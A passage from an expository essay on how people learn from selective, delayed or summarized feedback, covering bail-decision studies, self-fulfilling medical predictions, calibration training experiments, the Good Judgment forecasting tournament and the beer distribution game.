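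3. Count the missed court dates among the 800 who remain, and compare them with the strict judge's 136.

If 60 of the 100 people the model removed had missed their court date, 120 missed dates would remain. The model would have done better than the strict judge with the same number of people jailed. The method doesn't require guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. It also allows for information that judges have and the records lack, such as how a defendant behaved in court, as long as cases are assigned nearly at random.

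Kleinberg and colleagues applied this approach to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In their simulation, decisions based on a model's predictions could reduce failures such as missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more failures. A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. These judges have handled many cases, so experience with selective feedback evidently hasn't removed the mistakes, but neither study shows whether complete feedback would have.

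Comparing judges can't help with defendants whom no judge would release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes that some offenders may not be eligible for bail at all, and that standard statistical corrections don't work for them because those corrections need every kind of case to have some chance of a recorded outcome. It proposes treating cases that experts consistently reject as if they had turned out badly. Elwin's participants did much the same in their heads, and the method has the same weakness. It works well if the experts' shared judgments are right, but if they share a false belief, the computer learns it too. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in the outcomes of jailed defendants depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

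Statisticians are still improving these methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies the rules of thumb now in use and offers more rigorous ways to estimate how well a new system would perform. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of cases to different decision-makers as a natural experiment and works out what can be concluded from it. A researcher with a whole court's records can use such techniques, but an individual judge can't, because they see only the results of their own decisions.

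### Predictions of death that cause death

When a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors have to predict whether the brain will recover. If they conclude that it won't, they may advise the family to end life support, and the patient usually dies soon afterward. The records then show the poor outcome that the doctors predicted.

Suppose doctors judge 100 such patients to be hopeless, though 10 of them would have recovered with more time. If life support ends for all of them, they all die, and the doctors appear to have been right every time. Even a doctor who saw every outcome promptly and unambiguously would have learned to be certain that such patients are hopeless, when the right probability was 90%.

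Elmer and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate how often this happens, using data from a large North American trial of treatment for cardiac arrest. They looked at patients whose doctors withdrew life support within 72 hours because they expected a poor neurological outcome, although guidelines advised waiting longer. About a third of the patients who died in the hospital were in this group. By comparing the group with similar patients whose treatment continued, they estimated that 26% would have survived without the early withdrawal, and 16% would have survived with good function. The true figures may be lower, because doctors probably withdrew treatment from patients who were sicker in ways the data didn't record. But even much lower figures would mean that some predictions that seemed correct were wrong.

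Doctors can get better evidence from places where treatment is rarely withdrawn. In Italy and South Korea, for example, hospitals have often continued treating patients whom doctors elsewhere would have considered hopeless. Researchers there can check whether any patients recover after a test result that supposedly rules out recovery.

Statistical models can cause the same harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can lead doctors to make harmful decisions and still accurately separate good outcomes from bad ones after they start using it. Suppose doctors treat every patient with a certain cancer, and 60% of those with slow-growing tumors and 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive for a year. A model that predicts these rates is perfectly calibrated. The hospital then stops treating patients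 whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%, to spare them the side effects. But the treatment works especially well on fast-growing tumors, and without it only 15% of those patients survive for a year.

| | Slow-growing tumors | Fast-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 60% survive | 40% survive |
| Before the hospital uses the model | 60% survive | 40% survive |
| After the hospital uses the model | 60% survive | 15% survive |

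For every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors, 25 more die. Yet the model now seems better at telling the two groups apart, because the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 45. The hospital could notice that something is wrong, because the model's calibration has become worse. But if the hospital concludes that the model was too optimistic and lowers its 40% prediction to 15%, the model becomes perfectly calibrated again and treatment looks even more pointless than before.

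Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has been useless for their decisions. If doctors had used its predictions to change treatment in a way that affected survival, survival would no longer have matched those predictions. The model might still have spared patients some side effects, but it would not have helped anyone live longer. Good calibration is therefore a good sign in a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, but it can be meaningless or even a bad sign in someone whose predictions affect what happens.

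### Accepting some rejected cases at random

The most direct way to learn about rejected cases is to accept a few of them. The employer who hired 100 applicants and rejected 900 could hire another 50 chosen at random from the 900 and give them the same training. If the employer's judgment is worthless, about 40 of the 50 will succeed, the same 80% as among the employer's own choices. Managers shouldn't know which employees were chosen at random, because they might give more help to the ones the employer had preferred.

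Fifty people are enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between the two groups. The employer would also have to choose at random from all the rejected applicants. Hiring the 50 best of them would be cheaper, but it would show only whether the cutoff was in the right place, not how applicants far below it would have performed.

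The better the employer's judgment, the more extra failures the test causes. If only 60% of the rejected applicants would succeed after training, 30 of the 50 would do well instead of 40, so the test would cause ten extra failures. If the employer's judgment is worthless, the test causes no extra failures compared with hiring 50 more people in the usual way. An employer who is confident in their judgment will therefore expect many extra failures from the test, even if that confidence is an illusion.

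In 1979, the University of Texas Medical School at Houston ran something close to this test by accident. It had already chosen its 150 new students when it had to admit 50 more, and it took them from applicants it had initially rejected. DeVaul and colleagues (1987) followed both groups through medical school and the first year of further training, and found no meaningful difference in their performance. The school hadn't chosen the 50 at random, and all had been good enough to get an interview. But the admissions committee's preferences among the applicants it interviewed seem to have had little value for predicting performance, and the committee would probably never have found this out if the school hadn't had to admit more students.

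Random acceptance is harder to justify when mistakes hurt other people. If a court released some defendants at random, the victims of any resulting crimes would suffer much of the harm, which is one reason researchers rely on existing differences between judges. But jailing people who would have caused no trouble also does harm, and nobody knows how much without evidence from one of these methods. In intensive care, doctors couldn't ethically end treatment at random, but they could continue it longer for some patients they consider hopeless. That would mean more days of intensive care, distress for families, and some patients surviving with severe brain damage they would not have wanted to live with.

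## Laboratory experiments on feedback and training

Accepting a few rejected cases at random shows people outcomes they would otherwise never see, but people may not learn much from these outcomes. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenter decides who gets which feedback. People usually become better calibrated after seeing a summary of their own calibration. Feedback on single outcomes has helped in some experiments, made little difference in others, and occasionally made judgments worse.

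### Calibration training

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions each. For each question, participants chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. After each session, the researchers showed each participant their calibration curve, Brier score and overconfidence, and discussed these for five to ten minutes. They never told participants which answers were right, so any improvement came from performance feedback, not outcome feedback.

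Participants improved considerably after the first round of feedback, but the remaining ten sessions, with 2,000 more questions, added very little. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

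The speed of the gain suggests that people learned something simple. Someone who sees that a quarter of their "certain" answers were wrong can learn in one session to say "certain" less often. It is harder to tell which questions they can probably answer and which they probably can't, and a follow-up study gives little sign that the training improved this skill.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 questions to 15 of the trainees three months to a year after their training. They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and eight people who knew the research on calibration, including themselves.

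| Group | Answers correct | Confidence minus accuracy | Answers called certain | Correct when certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 points | 22% | 85% |
| Trained | 67% | −2.9 points | 10% | 96% |
| Calibration researchers | 75% | −6.8 points | 8% | 97% |

The trainees still used certainty sparingly months later. The researchers, who knew that people are usually overconfident, had overcorrected and become underconfident.

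But the trainees were no better at recognizing hard questions. Participants overall got 81% of the easier questions right and 58% of the harder ones, so their confidence should have been about 24 percentage points higher on the easier ones. The difference in the trainees' confidence was only about 30% as large as the difference in their accuracy, compared with 37% for untrained people and 60% for the researchers. As a result, all three groups looked more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledge that the trainees may have been the best calibrated only because the test was about as difficult as the ones they had trained on.

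### Outcomes compared with calibration feedback

Benson and Önkal compared the two kinds of feedback. Their participants forecast football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts, and received feedback before each of the last three. Learning the results of the games had very little effect. Feedback on calibration did improve calibration, again in a single step, but this time between the second and third sessions, after the second round of feedback. Fifty-five forecasts may have been too few to show a clear pattern, since someone who spread them evenly over six probabilities would have only about nine at each. The first curve for each of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees was based on 200 answers.

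Feedback on resolution had little more effect than outcome feedback. Forecasters learn from a low resolution score that they are bad at separating wins from losses, but the score doesn't help them pick the winner of the next game.

Outcome feedback worked better when Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) had people forecast stock prices. Calibration improved in every group, including the one that received only simple outcomes, but because all the groups got feedback, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from practice. Forecasters' skill improved if they received performance feedback or saw outcomes in the same format as their forecasts, but not if they saw outcomes in a simple form. A matching format presumably makes it easier to compare the forecast with the result.

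Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite several other studies in which outcome feedback improved calibration. They also cite two ways feedback can backfire. It can make overconfident people underconfident, or it can produce hindsight bias, in which people who have learned an answer feel they knew it all along and so become more confident.

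In theory, outcomes should matter a great deal. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) concluded that a perfectly consistent judge who learns the outcomes of all earlier events before judging the next one should always expect to be calibrated. Without outcomes, a consistent judge who regards a set of events as interchangeable should expect good calibration only if the judge also regards them as independent, so that learning about one would reveal nothing about the others.

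For example, suppose a buyer orders parts from a new factory and thinks it equally likely that 50% or 90% of them are sound. She should give the first part a 70% chance of being sound. If she never learns which parts were sound, she has to keep saying 70%. Her reasoning is correct, but she knows she will be miscalibrated because the true share is either 50% or 90%. If she sees the outcomes, she can tell after a few dozen parts which share is right.

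The buyer keeps count and needs to learn only one number, whereas the football forecasters had to find a pattern in their own errors from a list of results.

### Why a single outcome can mislead

Outcomes are even harder to use when people are learning which cues to rely on, because they may drop a good rule after it fails, like the doctor who kept switching diagnostic rules. Suppose a certain engine noise means a worn belt in 70% of cars and a loose pulley in the rest. A mechanic who correctly gives the belt a 70% chance, then finds a loose pulley, may be tempted to suspect the pulley next time.

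Suppose the belt is at fault in 70% of cars and one other part is at fault in the rest. A mechanic who always guesses the belt will be right 70% of the time, while one who always guesses whatever the last car had will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Both get prompt, accurate and unambiguous feedback, and the second does worse by reacting to it. A single failure is weak evidence against the belt rule, because that rule fails in three cases out of ten and a worthless rule that is right half the time fails in only five.

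Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1950s by having people predict a number or an event from several imperfect cues. Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) summarizes many of the experiments. In one, by Todd and Hammond (1965), 72 students estimated the number on the back of each card from the size of a circle on the front and the positions of a line across the circle and a pointer on its edge. Some students then turned each card over to see the number. Others received cognitive feedback based on the lens model, which let them compare how much they relied on each cue with how closely that cue was related to the number. Cognitive feedback helped more than seeing the number, and students who got both did no better than those who got cognitive feedback alone.

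In another experiment from 1965, Newton had participants predict students' grade averages from four cues without ever telling them any student's actual grades. Their accuracy still improved in all three conditions in which he told them how strongly each cue was related to grades. People can therefore learn to judge better without seeing outcomes themselves, but someone must have collected the outcomes to find out how strongly the cues are related to them.

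In 1973 Hammond, Summers and Deane reported that outcome feedback could make learning worse. One would expect this if people treat every miss as a reason to change their approach, as the mechanic did. In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed experiments on the effects of different kinds of cognitive feedback. As Balzer and colleagues recount, the review suggested that information about the task, such as how cues relate to outcomes, was what helped. Information about people's own way of judging seemed to matter less. A learner who is told only "you rely heavily on the circle's size" doesn't know whether that is too much.

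People can learn from outcomes alone if the task is simple enough. In an experiment that Holzworth describes, 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues and saw the right answer immediately after each one. Within 20 predictions, they were weighting the cues in the right order of importance. Halfway through, the experimenters reversed that order, swapping the most useful cue with the worthless one. The nurses took more than 40 further predictions to adapt. At that rate, a professional who learns the outcome of one case a week would need most of a year to adapt to a similar change.

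Cognitive feedback can also fail. In Castellan's experiment, mentioned earlier, 972 people did 300 trials each, and some of them received messages in addition to outcomes. None of these messages improved performance, and all except the percentage of correct answers lowered it.

*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* offers an explanation for why additional feedback has mostly helped when cues and outcomes are quantities, such as the size of a circle, and has failed or done harm when they are categories. People can easily guess that more of one quantity goes with more of another, but with categories they may not know whether a cue counts for or against an outcome. The paper's three experiments showed that feedback could work with categories too if it helped people learn this. Castellan's participants predicted one of two events from two-valued cues, so they may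 not have been able to use a figure for the strength of a relationship to improve their predictions.

### Feedback that lowers performance

Feedback can harm performance in many kinds of task. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But it made performance worse in more than a third of cases.

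Neither chance variation in the studies nor whether the feedback was positive or negative explained this. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention away from the task and toward themselves. A trainee who hears "you're worse than most of your colleagues" may think about their standing, while one who hears "your 90% judgments come true 70% of the time" has something to correct.

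These figures cover performance in general, so they don't show how often feedback harms calibration. The effects also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any single program. If they followed a bell curve with a third of them negative, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the average effect.

### Teaching the subject and teaching calibration

Many professionals learn about their subject throughout their careers without ever seeing a calibration curve. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared the effects of teaching people about a subject with those of giving them feedback on their calibration. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. After 100 slides, one group saw their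 own calibration curves and got a few minutes of individual advice. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged another 100 slides. The table shows overconfidence before and after, in percentage points.

| Group | Hard slides | Easy slides |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 19 → 11 | 4 → −2 |
| Art history lecture | 18 → 18 | 4 → 11 |
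| Neither | 19 → 17 | 5 → 2 |

The lecture raised students' accuracy from 57% to 71% on hard art slides and from 74% to 81% on easy ones. But their confidence rose just as much as their accuracy on the hard slides and twice as much on the easy ones, where it went from about 78% to 92%. Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence without improving students' ability to tell the periods apart.

The results for calibration feedback are weaker than the table suggests. The group that received this feedback didn't improve significantly more than the untrained group on a broader measure, the reliability part of the Brier score. Everyone took the second test in the same two-hour session, so the experiment can't show whether any effects lasted.

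The lecture's effect may help explain why experienced doctors and lawyers aren't consistently better calibrated than their juniors. If knowledge raises confidence at least as fast as accuracy, gaining expertise won't reduce overconfidence. But a half-hour lecture to beginners is very different from a career, and experience also brings failures that might make a person more cautious.

### Better calibration or just lower confidence?

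Training that lowers everyone's confidence will improve the calibration of people who start out overconfident, even if they learn nothing about when to be confident. To detect this, researchers need to test people on a task where they start out underconfident, as Kelly and Mandel did by accident.

In a study published in 2024, 70 Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. It gave them outcomes and calibration figures for several practice tests, and taught them techniques such as assuming their answer is wrong and thinking of reasons why. Before and after the course, the analysts answered true-or-false questions about the populations of cities and gave ranges meant to contain a city's population 90% of the time.

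The course considerably improved the analysts' ranges, which had been much too narrow. But on the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and became more so. After the course, they were still overconfident by more than ten points on the ranges and underconfident by more than ten points on the true-or-false questions. These errors nearly cancelled out, so overconfidence averaged over both tasks was only 1 point, down from 21. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other.

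Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident rather than better at judging how much they knew. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone seems unlikely to explain why the analysts' calibration worsened on one task. The course may have contributed by warning much more about overconfidence than about underconfidence. The two older experiments also fit Kelly and Mandel's interpretation. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's well-informed researchers were underconfident, and Stone and Opel's calibration feedback turned slight overconfidence on easy slides into slight underconfidence.

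The Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied were already underconfident in their work, so a course like this one could have made their forecasts less useful. Before deciding whom to train, an organization would need to measure its experts' calibration on their actual judgments to know whether they should be less confident.

### Forecasting tournaments

Most of these experiments were short and used questions that had little to do with the participants' lives. *Developing expert political judgment* criticizes earlier training studies for relying on students who may not care about mastering the task and using single sessions that can't show whether an improvement lasts. A few studies have followed people for longer. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts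 of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence.

In the largest test, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, sponsored a multiyear tournament in which five research groups forecast world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people over three years. The 344 questions had clear answers, usually within a year. One was whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The agency tried to exclude events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening.

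The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and also randomly chose who would receive an hour of training. The training taught forecasters to think in probabilities, consider how often similar events had happened before, and avoid overconfidence. It also included a short test with feedback.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
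|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training cut overconfidence by about two points, mostly by making people less confident, and the effect lasted throughout the forecasting year. Teams were more accurate than individuals. Untrained teams were also less overconfident than untrained individuals, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In an earlier analysis of the first two years, Mellers and colleagues (2014) also found that both training and teamwork improved individual forecasts.

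Even forecasters who worked alone without training were only about four points overconfident, compared with an average of nine in a review of earlier studies. Their errors were larger at the top of the scale, though. Forecasters said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in 84% of those. Moore and colleagues liken the forecasters to meteorologists, whose next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. The forecasters scored 0.14, but that was in the last week before each question closed, when the answer was often becoming clear.

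Every forecaster received Brier scores once ten questions had closed, and the scores were updated with every question after that. The experiment therefore can't show whether this feedback caused the good calibration. A tournament could withhold scores from some forecasters at random, but withholding outcomes that are in the news would be much harder.

The limited evidence suggests that feedback wasn't the main cause of the forecasters' good calibration. In the first month, their average confidence (59%) was already close to their accuracy (57%). Questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, so forecasters can't have learned many outcomes by then. Calibration improved somewhat from the beginning of a tournament year to the end, but people with three years' experience were no better calibrated than people with one. Feedback may still have kept forecasters from slipping back, and Moore and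 colleagues suspect that it helped the effects of training last.

Knowing they would be scored could have made forecasters careful from the first day, before any feedback arrived. They all knew that their forecasts would count toward a public ranking under a rule that rewards honest probabilities, so the tournament can't measure the effect of scoring either. Small prizes for accuracy made no detectable difference at the Warsaw bridge tournaments, but a public ranking may motivate people more.

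The forecasters were also unusual. They volunteered for work that paid at most a few hundred dollars a year, most spent several hours a week on it, and 26% had doctorates. They could choose which questions to answer, and the scoring encouraged them to skip those on which they expected to do worse than other forecasters. Their low overall level of overconfidence is therefore a poor guide to how other people would do. The comparison between trained and untrained forecasters isn't affected, because the researchers assigned training at random.

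Selection matters even more for the tournament's most famous participants, the "superforecasters." Each year the organizers gave this name to the most accurate 2% of forecasters and put them together in elite teams. Moore and colleagues left them out of their analysis in the second and third years. In a group of thousands, some people will reach the top 2% by luck, and lucky people should do worse the following year. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) explain in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that the superforecasters instead became more accurate, which suggests that much of their success was skill. They scored higher than other forecasters on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness, and updated their forecasts more often. But they also had better teammates, who shared more information and examined their failures more thoroughly. Since the organizers selected the best forecasters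 and changed their working conditions at the same time, their later improvement doesn't show how much an average forecaster would gain from the same conditions.

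## Simulations in which consequences arrive late

The tournament forecasters sometimes waited months for an outcome, but they then knew which forecast it belonged to. Someone who makes a series of decisions about one business, or follows a series of suggestions from an AI system, often can't tell which one led to a result. By the time a decision takes effect, the person has made several more, and the latest result reflects all of them. Delay therefore slows learning, and it can also lead people to credit or blame the wrong decision and become more confident in a mistake.

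In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman describe a plant manager who moves workers from production to process improvement. Output falls at once because fewer people are producing. The benefits take about a year to appear, but the manager expects them within three months. When they don't come, the manager puts the workers back on production, and output rises immediately. Both results seem to show that improvement programs don't work. The output figures are prompt and accurate, but they reflect the lost production hours and not yet the improvements.

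Researchers often study such problems with simulations, in which a company can go through ten years in an afternoon. Participants see every result of their decisions, so the difficulty of these tasks doesn't come from selective feedback.

### The beer distribution game

In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, four players form a supply chain. A retailer orders beer from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Orders and shipments both take time to travel, so beer arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. In each simulated week, every player:

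1. receives any beer that has arrived
2. reads the customer's new order and fills it, along with any unfilled orders, as far as the stock allows
3. records the remaining stock or backlog
4. decides how much to order from the supplier

Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The team with the lowest total cost wins. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

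The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's stock and the public buying 4 cases a week. The only external change comes in week 5, when demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there until the game ends at about week 36.

Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published in a journal in 1989) analyzed 11 games played by a total of 44 MIT students and business executives. Team costs averaged $2,028. A simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had would have reduced the average to $204.

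| Player | Highest weekly order | Largest backlog | Largest stock | Cost compared with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | 25 | 20 | 8 times |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 46 | 41 | 13 times |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | 49 | 12 times |
| Factory | 32 | 23 | 50 | 7 times |

Players ran short of beer, ordered more, and kept raising their orders while they waited. When it arrived, their stocks overflowed and they nearly stopped ordering. The swings in orders grew at each step up the supply chain, a pattern researchers call the bullwhip effect. On average, the public's orders rose by 4 cases a week, while the factory's rose by 28.

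After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what the public had ordered. Most drew demand climbing to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsing. Many were shocked to see the real figures, and some refused to believe them. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings, and many thought they needed better forecasts of demand. The players at the factory had some excuse, since the orders reaching them did swing wildly, but their teammates had caused those swings.

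### Forgetting what is already on order

Sterman compares the players' mistake to that of a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't arrived yet. He describes their ordering with a rule:

orders = expected demand + α(desired stock − stock − β × orders in transit)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. The parameter α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week. The parameter β is the share of orders in transit that the player counts, from 0 (ignoring each order until it arrives) to 1 (counting all of them). If the player counts orders in transit, the desired stock must also include the amount that should be in transit.

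Suppose two managers each want 12 cases in stock, and demand rises from 4 to 8 cases a week. Orders take four weeks to arrive. Both managers see at once that demand is now 8, and both use α = 0.5. The first has β = 0 and a desired stock of 12. The second has β = 1 and a desired stock of 36, which is the 12 cases in stock plus the 24 that should be in transit from the previous three weeks' orders when demand is 8. In the first week, both have 8 cases left in stock and 12 in transit. The first orders 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 10 cases, and the second orders 8 + 0.5 × (36 − 8 − 12) = 16.

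| Week after the rise | Stock, β = 0 | Order, β = 0 | Stock, β = 1 | Order, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | −4 | 16 | −4 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 11 | 30 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 16 | −2 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| 18 | −8 | 18 | 12 | 8 |

Negative stock is a backlog, and the figures are rounded. For the first four weeks, 8 cases leave each week and only 4 arrive, whatever the managers do, so both fall 16 cases short. The second manager orders 16 extra cases, half in the first week, and then returns to ordering 8. The first manager sees the stock still falling and has ordered 34 extra cases by week 7. The first manager's stock then climbs to 30, the manager stops ordering, and the cycle begins again with a deeper shortage.

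Smaller corrections would have helped the first manager, but a better forecast wouldn't have, because both managers knew the new demand exactly. With α = 0.25, the first manager's stock would have peaked at about 18 cases, and the swings would have died out. In the beer game, though, each player's swings carry into the next player's demand, and suppliers who run out of stock make the delay longer.

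When Sterman fitted the rule to each player's orders, it explained 71% of the variation on average. Players took an average of 34% of their orders in transit into account (β = 0.34), and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds into account, even though pennies on the board in front of them represented the beer in transit.

### Longer delays, side effects and repeated play

Later experiments varied the delay and the side effects of participants' decisions. A price cut, for example, might bring in more customers than the company can serve. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, varied delay and side effects in a game about managing stock. Rahmandad and colleagues cite this study and work by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer as evidence that delay harms decisions. In Brehmer's simulations, participants command firefighting units as a forest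 fire spreads. If the units' reports arrive late, participants send help based on where the fire was earlier.

Most of these participants had no experience of fighting fires, and in many studies people played only once. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, therefore gave 122 MIT students, most of them in business programs, a task closer to their training and had them repeat it. Each student launched a new product and, every quarter for ten simulated years, set its price and a target for production capacity. New capacity took a year to build on average. Sales grew quickly as buyers told their friends, then fell once most potential customers owned the product. The students played five such markets, which differed in the strength of word of mouth and the lifetime of the product.

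The delay caused trouble in one student's first game. The student planned to "grow at market pace" but fell behind demand and kept raising the capacity target, which reached 5 million units a quarter after orders had already peaked at 2.7 million. Capacity kept growing until quarter 18, when orders reached their lowest point.

Paich and Sterman compared the students' profits with those of a naive rule that projected recent growth forward, built capacity for half of the projected demand, and set prices at a fixed margin above costs. The rule did not account for market saturation, yet it outperformed the students in 87% of games. In the hardest market, students lost $121 million on average, while the rule made $229 million.

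With practice, the students' average profit rose from 13% of the rule's in the first game to about 60% in the fifth. However, they improved no more in the markets with strong side effects than in the others, where the gap was smaller to begin with. An analysis of their decisions suggests that they improved by learning roughly how large the market would be, building for that size early, and paying less attention to current demand in each new game. This worked because the potential market was the same size every time, whereas a real company's next product could sell ten times as much as its last or a tenth as much.

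The students saw the company's results immediately, but they never saw the result of any one decision on its own, because a quarter's profit depended on capacity decisions from the previous year or more. Paich and Sterman describe the feedback as immediate, comprehensive and accurate, which seems to satisfy Kahneman and Klein's condition for learning, but "immediate" applies only to the company's results.

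### Modeled learners who misjudge a delay

People might fail at these tasks because they reason badly, or because delay makes the tasks hard for anyone. To separate these explanations, Rahmandad and colleagues built four artificial learners and gave them a very easy problem. Each learner divides 100 units of effort among three activities, such as production, maintenance and process improvement. There is a single best division (50, 33 and 17 units), and payoffs fall smoothly on every side of it. The learners differ in sophistication:

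- One puts more effort into whatever has paid off in the past.
- One tries small random changes and moves toward those that raise the payoff.
- One tracks which activities rise and fall with the payoff, and does more of those that rise with it.
- One knows the exact form of the equation that determines the payoff, and has only to estimate its numbers from all the data so far.

With no delays, all four learners got close to the best division, earning between 94% and almost 100% of the highest possible payoff on average. Rahmandad and colleagues then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the learners still assumed that everything took effect at once. As the delay grew, all four did worse than picking a division at random and never changing it, which earns about 75%.

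Many of the learners also stopped searching. Suppose the plant manager gradually moves workers from maintenance to production. Output rises at first, and then neglected machines begin to fail. Eventually the gains and the failures balance, and a change in either direction seems to make things worse. The manager concludes that this is the best the plant can do and stops experimenting, though much better results are possible. The manager cannot tell from the output figures that their estimate of the delay is wrong.

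The published version, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), reports that all four learners reliably found the best division when they estimated the delays correctly. So delay is much less harmful if people know how long it is. The artificial learners could not revise their estimate of the delay, though a thoughtful manager might. Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge this, but they doubt that such revision is easy, because estimating a delay takes a lot of data and people often overlook delays even when they have the information.

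*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports a similar tendency to favor quick results in people. In the experiment, 249 people recruited online ran a simulated service company. They could keep wages low and jobs simple, or pay more for skilled staff doing complex work. The second strategy was 50% more profitable in the long run but cost money at first. The researchers randomly assigned participants to delays of different lengths. After four practice rounds of 24 quarters each, those with longer delays chose strategies closer to low pay and simple jobs, and earned less. The effect was clear, but delay, random noise in the results and participants' backgrounds together explained only 7% of the differences in performance.

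### Disagreement about the cause

Sterman attributes the beer game results to "misperceptions of feedback". In his view, people overlook how their own decisions change the situation they later respond to, and they underestimate how long those changes take. They therefore look for causes outside the system, as the players did when they blamed customers.

A more basic possibility is that people don't understand how quantities accumulate. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. Almost all could say when the most people entered (96%) and when the most left (95%). But only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave,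 so it is fullest when the two lines cross. Instead, 29% of students chose the moment when the number entering exceeded the number leaving by the most.

All the students had studied calculus, and the task involved no delays or decisions. In further experiments, simpler graphs, more familiar settings and stronger motivation didn't solve the problem. Beer in transit accumulates the same way as people in a store, so this misunderstanding could contribute to over-ordering. But nobody in the department store task had to order anything, and a person who misreads a graph might still remember a delivery due next week.

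The third explanation is that players don't trust each other. A wholesaler who suspects that the distributor will run out has a reason to order extra and to give less weight to beer that is supposedly on its way. A low β would then partly reflect caution. Two experiments suggest that distrust isn't the whole explanation. In Sterman (1989), *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, one person managed investment in a simulated economy with no other players, and still produced large cycles. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, told all the players in a beer game how customer demand would vary, and the swings still grew along the chain.

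A player who knows what customers might do still doesn't know what teammates will do. Croson, Donohue, Elena Katok and Sterman later called this uncertainty "coordination risk" and reported in 2014 that reducing it made orders steadier but didn't eliminate the swings. The three explanations are compatible, and the ordering rule can't distinguish between them because it measures how much of the beer in transit players ignored, not whether they forgot it, misunderstood it or doubted that it would come.

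### What helps

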